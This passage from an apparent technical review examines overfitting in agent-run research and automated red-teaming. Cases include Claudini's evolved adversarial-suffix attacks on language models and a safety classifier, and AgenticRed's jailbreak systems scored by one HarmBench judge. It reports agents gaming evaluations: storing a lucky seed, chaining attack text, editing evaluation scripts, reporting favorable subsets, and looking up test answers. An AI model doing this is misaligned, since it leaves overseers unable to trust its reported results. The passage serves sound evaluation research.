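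The 5% margin is generous for some datasets. Bertran and colleagues also ran reproducers with an empty prompt, which reached 79.2% accuracy on Folktables and 91.1% on SST-2. The best models in a later experiment reached 81.9% and 94.3%, so reproducers with no summary would have come within 5% of them. The evidence is stronger on Gene-Expr, where the empty prompt gave 61.8% and the best model in that experiment reached 74.9%.

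### Why a short description limits overfitting

The formal argument works by counting. Before anyone looks at the validation data, imagine a list $\mathcal{M}$ of every description that the reproducer could receive. Each description m leads to one model, $h_m$. Let $\hat{R}(h_m)$ be its error rate on the n validation examples and $R(h_m)$ its true error rate on all data of the same kind. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list satisfies

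$$\left|\hat{R}(h_m) - R(h_m)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of descriptions. In words, if a model depends on the validation data only through a choice from a fixed list, its validation score can't be far off unless the list is enormous or the validation set is small.

The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality. For a single model fixed in advance, the chance that the validation error differs from the true error by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of $|\mathcal{M}|$ models is at most $|\mathcal{M}|$ times this bound. Setting the result equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula. The guarantee covers all $|\mathcal{M}|$ models at once, so it holds however the explorer chose the description.

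The guarantee is weak for 32-token summaries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the formula allows an error of about 20 percentage points on 5,000 validation examples and 6 points on 50,000. The formula counts every possible string of 32 tokens, although most are gibberish and the compressor writes in a narrow technical shorthand. The guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model. A match between that model and the explorer's would suggest that the explorer's strategy was simple too, but wouldn't prove anything about the explorer's model.

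The argument also assumes that the agents get no other information about the validation data. A language model trained on the validation examples would violate this assumption. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because the explorers needed many rounds to find their best models, but they can't rule it out. The same concern applies to attacks evolved on a public list of goals such as AdvBench, because the language model writing the attacks may have been trained on that list.

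### One bit per attempt

In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues limited the explorer's feedback instead of what it could pass on. After each attempt, the explorer learned only whether the new model had beaten the best one so far. On held-out data from all eight datasets, its final models did as well as or slightly better than those of explorers that saw the full score, so seeing the full score apparently helped little.

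This arrangement gives a guarantee for the explorer's own models. Everything it knows about the validation data is a string of yeses and noes, so one only has to count the possible strings. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to compare it with. If there are at most T attempts, the number of ways to place the other j − 1 improvements among the remaining T − 1 attempts is

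$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

For T = 50 and j = 7 this is about 14 million. The margin of error at the j-th improvement is then

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

Bertran and colleagues allowed at most seven improvements and wanted all seven margins to hold together with 95% confidence, so they set δⱼ to 0.05/7, or about 0.007. The logarithm is about 5.6 at the first improvement, where N₁ is 1, and about 22.1 at the seventh. With 5,000 examples, dividing each logarithm by 10,000 and taking the square root gives margins of 2.4 and 4.7 percentage points.

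The table applies the same formula to smaller validation sets, with the margins in percentage points.

| Examples | First improvement | Fourth improvement | Seventh improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.7 | 39.3 | 47.0 |
| 200 | 11.9 | 19.7 | 23.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 8.8 | 10.5 |
| 5,000 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 |

Many attack benchmarks have about 50 goals. If an attack succeeds on 45 of them after seven improvements, the formula guarantees only that its true success rate is at least 43%. Bertran and colleagues also derive a tighter version for scores far from 50%, which raises that minimum to about 46%. If an attack succeeds on 30 of the 50, the formula guarantees only that its true success rate is between 13% and 100%.

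This is a worst-case bound, so the actual gap may be smaller. If 50 equally good attacks had independent scores, selection bias alone would raise the best one's score by about 16 points on average. In the experiments with 5,000 to 50,000 examples, the tighter version of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the observed differences between validation and held-out accuracy were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

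The cap on improvements makes the margin much smaller. If any of the 50 attempts could count as an improvement, there would be 2⁴⁹ possible strings, and the margin with 50 examples would be about 61 points. The guarantee holds only if the researcher sets both limits before the search starts.

Most attack loops don't meet the other conditions either. Gautam and colleagues' agent, for example, reads sample replies and the judges' reasons, which give it far more than one bit of information. A hand-written list of goals is also not a random sample of all harmful requests. Even a tight margin would apply only to new goals of the same kind, with the same target model and judge.

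### Agents that trained on the validation data

If short descriptions explain the lack of overfitting, it should be impossible to rebuild an overfitted model from a short description. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation examples with their answers and told them that their "SOLE OBJECTIVE" was to maximize the validation score. For five of the datasets, they also used smaller validation sets, with only 200 examples for CIFAR-10 and 500 for ImageNet, and they added wrong labels to two of the five.

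The agents soon found that training on the validation examples was the easiest way to raise the score. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the held-out result. Reproducers working from 128-token summaries lost this advantage every time, and their results followed the held-out results. They also failed to reproduce the validation result at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints. As a test for overfitting, failure to reproduce therefore caught all 38 cases and raised false alarms at 9% of the other checkpoints.

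This case was easy to catch, though, because the reproducers had no validation data to train on and had instructions to ignore any part of a strategy that used it. A thousand-token summary would probably have failed too. The experiment shows that a fresh agent without the data can expose this kind of cheating, but it provides less evidence about overfitting that builds up slowly when an agent sees only scores.

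### Gaps on MLE-bench

On MLE-bench, a collection of past Kaggle competitions, research agents seem to have a larger problem. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which agents won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often when the final model was chosen by its test score instead of its validation score. Nobody could choose this way in a real competition, because the test answers are hidden.

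The 9 to 13 point figure also overstates the harm from overfitting, because choosing by test score adds its own selection bias. It is therefore an upper limit on what a better way of choosing the final model could gain.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. In the earlier set-up, agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores. The new system, AIRA2, split the available data once into 80% for training, 10% for guiding an evolutionary search and 10% for choosing the final model. A separate program did the scoring, and the agents never saw the answers for either 10% portion.

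They compared both versions on 30 competitions, measuring roughly the percentage of human entries each agent beat. When agents scored themselves, the result was 56.8% after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72 hours. With the fixed external scoring, it rose from 71.8% to 76.0%, even though the agents had less training data.

Test results kept improving as the search went on, even when the final model was chosen on the same 10% of the data that the search had used. Overfitting to that data should have made them worse. Choosing the final model on the untouched 10% instead made only a marginal difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation, not memorization. When each model has its own random split of the data, a mediocre one can win because its split was easy. This is still selection bias, but a fixed split removes much of it.

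Some of the false scores came from bugs. In one competition, an agent's program stored the correct answers as words but set the scoring function to expect numbers. The function then reported zero error for any predictions. A search guided by this score would never replace the program as its best candidate. As with the libtiff tests that checked only the exit code, new data would not have revealed the flaw.

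A fixed split doesn't stop agents from finding the answers elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks from another benchmark, AIRS-Bench, where it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code, they found problems with five of those 11. On one task, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, which included the test answers, and built a table to look them up. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with the published best of 0.78. Because that test score was worthless, comparing it with the validation score would not have helped.

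### Memorized verses

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) saw memorization in a much smaller dataset. Their application checks recitations of the Quran. A program had to work out which verses appeared in an error-filled transcript of a recording, divide the transcript by verse, and reject recordings that were not recitations. The score was the sum of three error rates, so lower was better. A program that rejected everything scored 2.0.

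Two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, attempted the task in three runs each. A run ended after 30 experiments or one hour, or earlier if progress stalled. The agents used all 258 recordings for development, leaving no held-out set. After each experiment, the agent got a report listing its mistakes and the correct verse numbers.

Both agents found the same general method, and after 13 experiments Codex was only moderately ahead. Claude then stopped, with scores of 0.062 to 0.088, and described its remaining errors as unwinnable. Codex kept going in all three runs and reached 0.005 to 0.010, mostly by adding special cases, including one that matched a single garbled transcript directly to its verse.

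Each verse has a six-digit number, so Askarbekuly and colleagues could count the different verse numbers written into the final code. Codex's programs contained 39, 19 and 41 of them, and Claude's contained none. The count includes any numbers that had a legitimate use, so some may not be memorized answers.

Bertran's explorers received one number, or one bit, summarizing thousands of examples. Codex had only a few hundred examples and could read the correct answer to each one it got wrong. Attack loops with 50 goals and detailed feedback are closer to the recitation task, although their feedback contains no correct answer to copy.

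Askarbekuly and colleagues never scored these programs on held-out data. Instead, they reran the experiment with 151 recordings for development and 107 held out. They removed the correct answers from the reports, told both agents about the held-out set, and isolated the runs from each other. None of the new programs contained memorized verse numbers.

| Run | Development score | Held-out score | Held-out score without rejection errors |
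|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

Codex had the larger generalization gap in every run, but its programs had a lower average error than Claude's at finding and dividing verses in new recordings (0.085 compared with 0.121). Codex's extra effort on the development recordings did not fully carry over, but it did no harm. Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected from the first experiment that Codex's programs would transfer poorly.

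Codex had one bad result because it failed to reject a single recording. Only two of the held-out recordings were not recitations, so that one failure added 0.5 to the score. This made Codex's average held-out score worse than Claude's (0.251 against 0.121), although two of its three runs were better than two of Claude's.

Four things changed at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one stopped the memorization. Hiding the correct answers may have been enough, since Codex had been copying them from the reports. The isolation was also needed to keep information from passing between runs. In a discarded first attempt, a Codex run had used the shared version history to read earlier logs and the unfinished program of a Claude run. Claude had twice saved advice for future runs in its long-term memory.

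The developers now use the best Codex program in their application. It scored 0.079 on the held-out recordings, compared with 0.760 for the hand-built program it replaced, but 0.5 of the older program's score came from one missed rejection. Without rejection errors, the scores are 0.079 and 0.26. The developers also chose the winner by its held-out score, so that score is no longer a held-out result for that program.

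## Claudini, where agents rewrite attack algorithms

In *Claudini*, agents similar to those in the recitation experiment wrote attacks on language models rather than ordinary software. The researchers tested the resulting attacks on new data, on other models and on a different task.

Both projects follow autoresearch, a template by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. As Askarbekuly and colleagues describe it, an agent may edit the training file but not the evaluation file, and it keeps only the changes that improve the score. The agent in *Claudini* starts with 33 published attack algorithms and their results. In each of about 100 rounds, it writes a new variant and scores it on a fixed set of training targets. Later rounds can build on any earlier variant. The agent works without supervision, but people can step in if it gets stuck or starts to game the score.

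### A search inside a search

The agent's programs are algorithms for finding attacks. Given a model and a desired output, each one keeps changing a short piece of input text until the model gives that output or the computing budget runs out. It needs the model's weights, so it works only on models that the tester can run directly.

There are therefore two searches, one inside the other. The inner search is supposed to fit a single case, because the text it finds only has to work for one output. Overfitting is a concern only for the outer search, which the coding agent runs, because the algorithms it finds should also work on new targets.

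Most of the experiments used a task with no harmful content. Each target was a sequence of ten tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, and the algorithm had to find 15 input tokens that would make the model produce that sequence. The score is called the loss. Averaged over the ten tokens, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\ln p_i$$

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th target token, after the input and the earlier target tokens. Lower is better. A loss of 4 means a typical probability of about 2% per token, and a loss of 0.25 means about 78%. The task needs no judge, so an attack can't score well by fooling one.

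The researchers chose random sequences as targets because a model may produce an ordinary sentence easily even when the algorithm is weak, whereas a random sequence has no pattern to exploit. The agent worked with five targets, and the researchers then tested the finished algorithms on new random targets that the agent could not access.

### Two of the four agents kept their gains

The researchers compared the agents with two baselines on the model Qwen-2.5-7B. The untuned baseline is the strongest published algorithm with its original settings. For the tuned baseline, the researchers ran Optuna, a program that adjusts numerical settings automatically, for 100 trials on each of 25 published algorithms and took the best result from all 2,500.

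| Method | Training loss | Test loss | Gap | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned baseline | 3.78 | 4.02 | 0.24 | |
| Optuna-tuned baseline | 1.70 | 2.45 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 103% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 | −0.04 | 108% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 | 1.04 | 71% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 | 1.75 | 20% |

The last column shows each method's improvement over the untuned baseline on the test targets, divided by its improvement on the training targets. Optuna, for example, improved the training loss by 2.08 and the test loss by 1.57, so 75% of its improvement carried over to the test targets.

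Opus and Kimi kept all of their gains. GLM's algorithm halved the training loss but only slightly beat the untuned baseline on new targets, so most of its gain was specific to the five training targets. GPT-5.5 kept about the same share as Optuna. *Claudini* contrasts Optuna's settings, which "quickly overfit", with Claude's algorithms, which did not. That is true of Claude, but two of the other three agents had larger gaps than Optuna.

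As in the classification experiments, a smaller gap doesn't mean a better program. GPT-5.5 has a larger gap than Optuna but also a lower test loss.

These numbers are also noisy. In a related comparison on the same model, the test loss had a standard deviation of 1.5 for the untuned I-GCG algorithm and 1.3 for a version tuned with Optuna. If losses vary that much from target to target, an average over five targets has a standard error of about 0.6. Optuna's gap of 0.75 is only slightly larger than that, and the difference between Opus and Kimi on the test targets is not meaningful. GLM's gap of 1.75 is harder to explain by chance.

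But all the methods faced the same training targets, so some of the noise affects them equally. The baseline can serve as a reference attack because nobody had tuned it to the five targets. Its gap of 0.24 suggests that the new targets were slightly harder. The larger gaps of GPT-5.5 and GLM are therefore probably due mostly to overfitting.

### What the agents could do that Optuna could not

Opus needed only six experiments to beat the best of Optuna's 2,500 trials on the training targets. One reason is that Optuna could only change the numbers inside one algorithm at a time, whereas an agent could take parts from several. The researchers traced the origins of the evolved algorithms and found that most of the progress came from combining existing methods and adjusting their settings, and that really new ideas were rare.

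In separate runs, Opus and Kimi arrived at the same combination of two published methods, differing mainly in the values of three settings. Bertran and colleagues' proposed explanation implies that an algorithm this easy to describe should carry over to new data. However, an Optuna-tuned algorithm is just as easy to describe and kept less of its gain.

Selection bias may explain part of that difference, because Optuna had 2,500 chances to find settings that happened to suit the five targets, while an agent had only about 100.

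The agents did much worse without the library. The researchers repeated the experiment with agents that started from a single older algorithm, GCG, and had internet access instead of the other 32 methods. The best training loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12 for Opus and from 1.06 to 6.03 for GPT-5.5. Opus found another published method online and used it, while GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings. Without the library, even Opus did worse than Optuna, which had 25 algorithms to tune.

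In an independent comparison on a different task, an Opus 4.6 agent tied with Optuna's standard method. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods for improving the script that trains a small language model, giving each method three runs with 24 hours of computing time per run. Optuna's method could adjust 14 settings, and the agent could rewrite the code. From a starting score of about 0.991, where lower is better, Optuna reached 0.9768 on average and the agent 0.9770. Both methods' scores varied by about 0.002 or more between runs. An agent using a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached only 0.9814.

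The best method in that study was a hybrid, which reached 0.9739. An evolutionary algorithm proposed every change, and on 30% of trials Opus was given the proposal and the algorithm's internal state and could replace the proposal with its own.

The two studies may have reached different results because Optuna could tune settings but could not combine algorithms. The 14 settings probably covered most of what anyone could improve in the training script, whereas the largest gains in *Claudini* came from combining algorithms. The scores Ferreira and colleagues report are also the best validation scores found during each search, so they measure how well the methods search but don't show which results would hold up on new data.

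### Five models, two of them new

In the main Opus run, the researchers switched to another target model whenever progress stalled. The agent worked on Qwen-2.5-7B for 19 experiments, on Llama-2-7B for the next 44, and on Gemma-7B for the rest. The researchers then tested the algorithms with new random targets on those three models and on two that the search had not used, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

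Averaged over the five models, the best evolved algorithms had a loss of under 2, compared with 2.51 for the best Optuna-tuned baseline and 3.23 for the best untuned one. But the lead did not hold on every model:

- On Llama-3-8B, which was new, the better evolved algorithms got below 1, while the best Optuna-tuned baseline overall had a loss of 2.01.
- On Gemma-2-2B, which was also new, the evolved algorithms had losses of roughly 0.7 to 0.9. An untuned published algorithm, ADC, had 0.27.
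- On Llama-2-7B, the evolved algorithms ended up a little above 4. The untuned I-GCG had 3.41 and a tuned version of GCG had 3.05.

The evolved algorithms won on one of the two new models and lost on the other, and they also lost on a model that the agent had worked on for 44 experiments. Overfitting to the target models should have produced good results on the three old models and worse ones on the two new ones. ADC's result on Gemma-2-2B is also odd, because ADC is one of the two methods that Opus and Kimi combined. The changes that helped so much on Qwen-2.5-7B evidently made ADC worse on Gemma-2-2B.

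The algorithm with the best average may not be the strongest on a particular model, so a developer testing that model should run several algorithms, including the published ones.

### One request for training and 40 for testing

The researchers also ran the loop twice against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the model labeled a harmful request as safe. The agent scored its algorithms on a single request from the public list ClearHarm. The researchers tested them on 40 other requests from the list, all on one broad subject.

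| Algorithm | Training loss | Test loss | Success rate on the 40 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG (published) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| MAC (published) | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| TAO (published) | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| Evolved, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Evolved, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

The evolved algorithms have much smaller gaps than the published ones, even though one would expect a search on a single request to overfit badly. The gaps of I-GCG, MAC and TAO can't come from the agent's search, because nobody had evolved these algorithms on the training request. That request may have been easier than the other 40. Whatever the cause, the gaps in this table can't be used to measure overfitting.

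The computing budget also changed, from 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per attack during the search to 300 times as many in the test. The training losses in the table probably come from a larger budget than the search used, because a log of the first run lists a training loss of 1.20 for the algorithm that has 0.30 in the table. The log lists 4.56 for the agent's own version of I-GCG.

This would explain why the published algorithms have the lower training losses. With little computing time, the evolved algorithm had a much lower loss on the training request. With much more time, every algorithm nearly solved that request, so the loss no longer showed which algorithm was better. Hillis had the same difficulty when nearly all of his sorting networks passed most of the random tests.

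For each run, the researchers report the algorithm with the highest success rate on the 40 test requests, so the 80% success rate is not a held-out score and includes some selection bias.

A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how much luck could have raised the best score. If all 100 algorithms in a run were only as good as I-GCG, with a true success rate of 48%, and the researchers tested all of them, the best score would be about 67% on average, assuming the scores were independent. The two runs reached 75% and 80%, so luck can't explain the whole lead. I-GCG's 48% may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers picked it as the strongest of 33 published algorithms by its score on the same 40 requests.

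An appendix gives the winner of the first run a success rate of 40% instead of 75%. The lower figure is probably left over from an earlier test with a smaller budget. If so, changing the protocol nearly doubled the same algorithm's success rate on the same model, a difference about as large as the one between the evolved and published algorithms.

Some of the same researchers later used a stricter procedure in *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They started from the best attack in *Claudini* and let an agent improve it for 50 rounds on six development examples, with the random seed, attack length, budget and test for success fixed in advance. The algorithm they selected succeeded on three of the six examples, and they ran it on a separate set of 100 only after selecting it. Choosing an algorithm on six examples is very imprecise, but it can't inflate the score on the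 other 100.

Shilov and colleagues drew those 100 examples from cases where a simple fixed attack had failed, so the examples were harder than a random sample. A drop from the development score to the held-out score would therefore not by itself be evidence of overfitting.

### Two shortcuts

Late in one of the safeguard runs, the agent stopped improving its algorithm and started to game the protocol. Each attack begins from random text determined by a number called the seed. The agent tried many seeds and wrote the best one into its program, and after further tuning around that seed the training loss fell from 1.19 to 0.60. It then started each attack from the finished text of the previous one. The budget applied to each attack separately, so computing time could add up across attacks without exceeding the limit, and the training loss fell to 0.03.

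None of this helped on the held-out requests, because the stored seed and text suited only one request and the algorithm itself had not improved. The researchers labeled these versions as reward hacking and excluded them when picking the winner.

The instructions released with the code tell the agent not to override the budget, the length of the attack or the choice of model. The example settings use three targets and one fixed seed to score each algorithm. The fixed seed makes scores repeatable, but the agent can also tune its algorithms to that seed.

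Lucky seeds can inflate a score even if nobody looks for them. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a search that scored each candidate with three seeds. The best score in the search was 0.71. All three finalists from an evolutionary method scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower on fresh seeds than they had in the search. Selection bias would explain these drops, but three finalists from a random search did better on fresh seeds, so differences between the sets of seeds may have contributed.

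*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a remedy for agents that tune control systems. The software first measures how much the score varies when only the seed changes. It then reruns the top few candidates on new seeds and accepts an improvement only if it clearly exceeds that variation. Rerunning on new seeds would have caught the stored seed in the safeguard run, but catching a stored text that no longer depends on the seed would also require new requests.

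Some of the research agents in the previous section also gamed their tests. In a pilot study for *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents tried to improve published results on 12 scientific tasks and severely gamed the evaluation on five. Some reported their score on only a favorable part of the test set, and others changed the evaluation script or wrote the final outputs directly into the program.

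The second shortcut appeared in the random-token task. The input had room for 15 tokens and the target had only 10, so an input could contain the target and a request to repeat it. The researchers knew this solution existed, but only GPT-5.5 found it. One of the attack algorithms it wrote started the search from an unintended point, apparently to exploit this solution, and reached a loss of 0.09 on the training targets and 0.04 on the new ones.

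Both losses are lower than those of any method in the earlier table, and the variant did no worse on new targets than on old ones. Anyone who chose an algorithm by held-out score would have picked this one. Random targets had ruled out shortcuts based on the meaning of the text, but this shortcut works for any target short enough to fit in the input.

The GPT-5.5 variant fell behind on a different task, where the unintended starting point presumably gave it no advantage. New targets were enough to expose the stored seed and text, but this variant, like the sorting program that returned an empty list, needed a different test.

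### A different model and a different task

The researchers then tested the algorithms from the random-token runs on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model reads. The test had 50 cases, and an attack succeeded if the model answered with one fixed, harmless word. The best evolved algorithm succeeded in all 50 cases, and the best Optuna-tuned baseline in 41 (82%).

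The search used neither the model nor the task, so this is a stricter test than new random targets. The difference is also too large to be luck, because an algorithm with a true success rate of 82% would succeed in all 50 independent cases in only about one of every 20,000 sets of 50.

The choice of algorithms raises a smaller doubt. The researchers normally limited their comparison on five models to algorithms that had set a new record on the training targets. They made an exception for one that had narrowly missed a record, because it did so well on Meta-SecAlign, so this choice was again based on a test score. But *Claudini* also reports 100% for another algorithm that had qualified by its training loss, so the result doesn't depend on the exception.

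The researchers take the transfer as evidence that their agents found algorithms that are better in general, not just for a few models or targets. They argue that anyone proposing a new defense should at least test it against attacks that agents develop this way. They also regard their results as a lower limit on what such agents can do, because the agents had to run a complete attack to test each idea and could not try out parts of it as a person would.

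The evidence for better algorithms is strong on Qwen-2.5-7B and Meta-SecAlign-70B, but the algorithms lost to published methods on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, which counts against a general advantage. The new task also resembled the old one, since both require the algorithm to make a model produce an exact piece of text, which a computer can check without a judge. Many red-teaming benchmarks instead need a judge to decide whether a long reply is harmful.

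## AgenticRed, where one judge guides the search

In AgenticRed, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5 write complete red-teaming systems. They used the same judge to guide the search and to score the reported results, so the systems could overfit to the judge as well as to the goals.

### Three candidates in each generation

Each system is a program that takes a goal, has another language model (Mixtral-8x7B) write attempts, and sends them to the target. The search keeps an archive of systems and their success rates. The archive started with two systems, which were tested against the target Llama-2-7B. Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers, succeeded on 4% of the goals, and an adaptation of a published attack called AdvReasoning succeeded on 50%.

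Every generation then goes through the same steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the archive and writes three new systems.
2. Each system runs on 16 goals. If it crashes, GPT-5 gets the error message and corrects the code.
3. The system with the highest success rate runs on 50 goals and joins the archive with that score.

If three systems each have a true success rate of 50% and are tested on only 16 goals, selection bias raises the winner's score by about 11 percentage points on average. Running the winner on 50 goals before it enters the archive removes much of this inflation, but not all, because the 50 include some of the first 16.

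Yuan and colleagues also tried writing only one system per generation. Their best result after ten generations was 6 points lower, which they take as a sign that competition helps. But 6 points is only three goals out of 50, so a single run of each version isn't enough to tell whether competition made the difference.

The goals came from the standard part of HarmBench, a public red-teaming benchmark. The search used only half of them, according to an appendix. Yuan and colleagues then ran the best system on the other half with three random seeds. They report success rates of 96% on Llama-2-7B, 98% on Llama-3-8B and 100% on a third open model. AdvReasoning had reached 60% and 88% on the two Llama models.

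The 98% came from a new search against Llama-3-8B, so it shows that the method works on a second model, not that one system works on both. Yuan and colleagues don't list separate development scores with these results, so the generalization gap is unknown. However, they ran the winner of each generation on the held-out goals, and the winners' success rate rose as the search went on, which would not have happened if the search had only memorized its own goals.

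The comparison with older attacks is less fair than it looks, because the best evolved system may owe some of its lead to making more attempts. It used 339 queries per success, compared with 48 for AdvReasoning and 6 for AutoDAN-Turbo, another published attack.

### A judge that HarmBench reserves for reporting

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has rules meant to prevent overfitting to its judge. Of its 510 goals, 100 are for developing attacks and defenses, and the other 410 are only for reporting results. It also has two trained judges, called classifiers in the paper. The one for reporting is a version of Llama-2-13B, and the one for development is a version of Mistral-7B trained on half as much data.

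An attack that checks its own success while it runs may use the development judge or any other judge its designer chooses, except the reporting judge. Mazeika and colleagues forbid optimizing directly on the test metric under any circumstances, because several earlier attacks had used the same judge to check success during the run and to report results.

The AgenticRed search used the Llama-2-13B judge throughout. It probably also used goals that HarmBench reserves for reporting. The benchmark has 200 standard goals, and only 40 of them are in the development set. If Yuan and colleagues divided all 200 in half, at least 60 of their 100 search goals came from the reporting set. Their own held-out half makes up for this because the search never saw the goals used for the final score, but nothing similar makes up for using the same judge throughout.

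Other researchers have followed HarmBench's rules. Pahwa and colleagues, for example, used its development goals and development judge to train their attackers and guards.

Even the official arrangement only partly protects against overfitting to the development judge. Mazeika and colleagues compared both judges with human labels on about 600 replies. The development judge made 51 mistakes and the reporting judge 41, and 26 of these were on the same replies. If the mistakes were independent, the judges would have shared only three or four. So if an attack exploits a mistake of the development judge, the reporting judge has roughly an even chance of making the same mistake, although Mazeika and colleagues consider the judges different enough.

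### How a search finds the judge's mistakes

The judge had an unusually large role in AgenticRed because the systems themselves could call it. GPT-5 received a ready-made function that returned the judge's verdict on a reply and the probability behind that verdict. A system could use the probability to improve its next attempt and stop as soon as the judge classified a reply as a success.

This makes rare mistakes matter much more. Suppose a judge wrongly passes one harmless reply in 100. If an attack gets one try per goal, these mistakes add at most one percentage point to its success rate. If it gets 100 tries and stops at the first reply the judge passes, and the mistakes are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 63% of the goals. Real mistakes are not independent, and judges easily recognize a plain refusal, so the actual effect should be smaller, but it still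 grows with the number of tries.

The search over systems adds to the problem, because a system that benefits from the judge's mistakes can enter the archive and serve as an example for later systems, even if GPT-5 has no intent to exploit those mistakes.

A crude trick would probably fail against this judge. Mazeika and colleagues found that it correctly classified 98% of random harmless paragraphs and 93% of harmful replies that answered a different request. An older method that looks for typical refusal phrases got only 28% and 35% right.

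Judges make more mistakes on less obvious cases. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, had three experts label replies to attacks, added some harmless examples, and compared six judges on the resulting 300 cases. The HarmBench judge agreed with the experts 78% of the time and counted 27% of the cases they considered harmless as successful attacks. Llama-3-70B with a suitable prompt agreed 91% of the time and made that mistake on 12% of the harmless cases.

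*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study with 6,642 human labels, reports the most pessimistic results. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench goals. People then rated only the replies that one judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had scored as harmful. By the published counts, they considered only 1,437 of these replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper's text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.) The raters were not especially strict, since they counted partial compliance as harmful.

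The researchers then tested four other judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Their average accuracy was only slightly better than guessing. On unmodified requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for one target model and 58% for another.

Judges may be more accurate on ordinary replies than they were in this study, which had removed everything that StrongREJECT rated harmless, including most plain refusals, the easiest cases. But the low accuracy is relevant here because an attack search also selects for replies that one judge has already rated harmful.

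The study also included two versions of one attack, only one of which used a judge's feedback while it ran. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B, another judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful reply above a harmless one 64% of the time for the version without feedback and 48% of the time for the version with it. Guessing would give 50%. This difference is what one would expect if the feedback had steered the attack toward replies that judges misread, but the comparison covers only one target model.

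Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, shows the effect of many tries. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of any attack. After the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its judged successes that people confirmed, Best-of-N had the lowest.

### A second judge and five human raters

Yuan and colleagues knew that the HarmBench judge sometimes counts harmless replies as successful attacks and that their search might exploit this, so they rescored their systems with StrongREJECT, which rates the quality of a harmful reply from 0 to 1. The averages for the three open models were 0.58, 0.59 and 0.85. An earlier version, from February 2026, gave 0.48 instead of 0.58 for Llama-2-7B.

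The 96% is a success rate on HarmBench and the 0.58 is an average StrongREJECT score, so the difference between them is not a loss of 38 points. Ten replies that each score 0.6 have an average of 0.6, and so do six replies that score 1 and four that score 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the success rate is 100% in the first case and 60% in the second. HarmBench also counts a reply as a success if the target clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the result is wrong. A small model such as Llama-2-7B can comply and still give a poor answer, which would lower only the StrongREJECT score.

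Comparing attacks under the same judge is more useful. In the February version, AgenticRed scored 0.48 on Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.12 for AutoDAN-Turbo, and 0.59 on Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.23. The HarmBench judge alone therefore doesn't explain AgenticRed's lead on these models.

Against GPT-4o-mini, the same version of AgenticRed succeeded on 100% of the goals according to the HarmBench judge, but its StrongREJECT score was 0.60, below the 0.74 of an older attack, PAIR. PAIR's score comes from an earlier evaluation by other researchers, who may have used different goals. Even so, AgenticRed probably overfit to the HarmBench judge, which guided its search, since it had a perfect score under that judge but fell behind an older attack under another.

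A second judge can't reveal mistakes that both judges make. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on several goals and were still consistently wrong. Averaging their scores did not help much.

Human raters are a better check. Yuan and colleagues had five people rate 200 responses, of which the HarmBench judge had counted 151 as successes and 49 as failures. The raters confirmed 91% of the successes the judge reported (its precision). The judge correctly rejected 75% of the responses that the raters considered failures (its specificity) and counted the rest, about 13 of 52, as successes. Chao and colleagues had found a similar false positive rate, 27%, on other responses.

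The high precision means that most of the judged successes in this sample were real. If it also holds for the best system on Llama-2-7B, about 87 percentage points of the reported 96% are confirmed successes. But the 200 responses can't be a plain random sample from that system, because the judge would then have passed about 192 of them, not 151.

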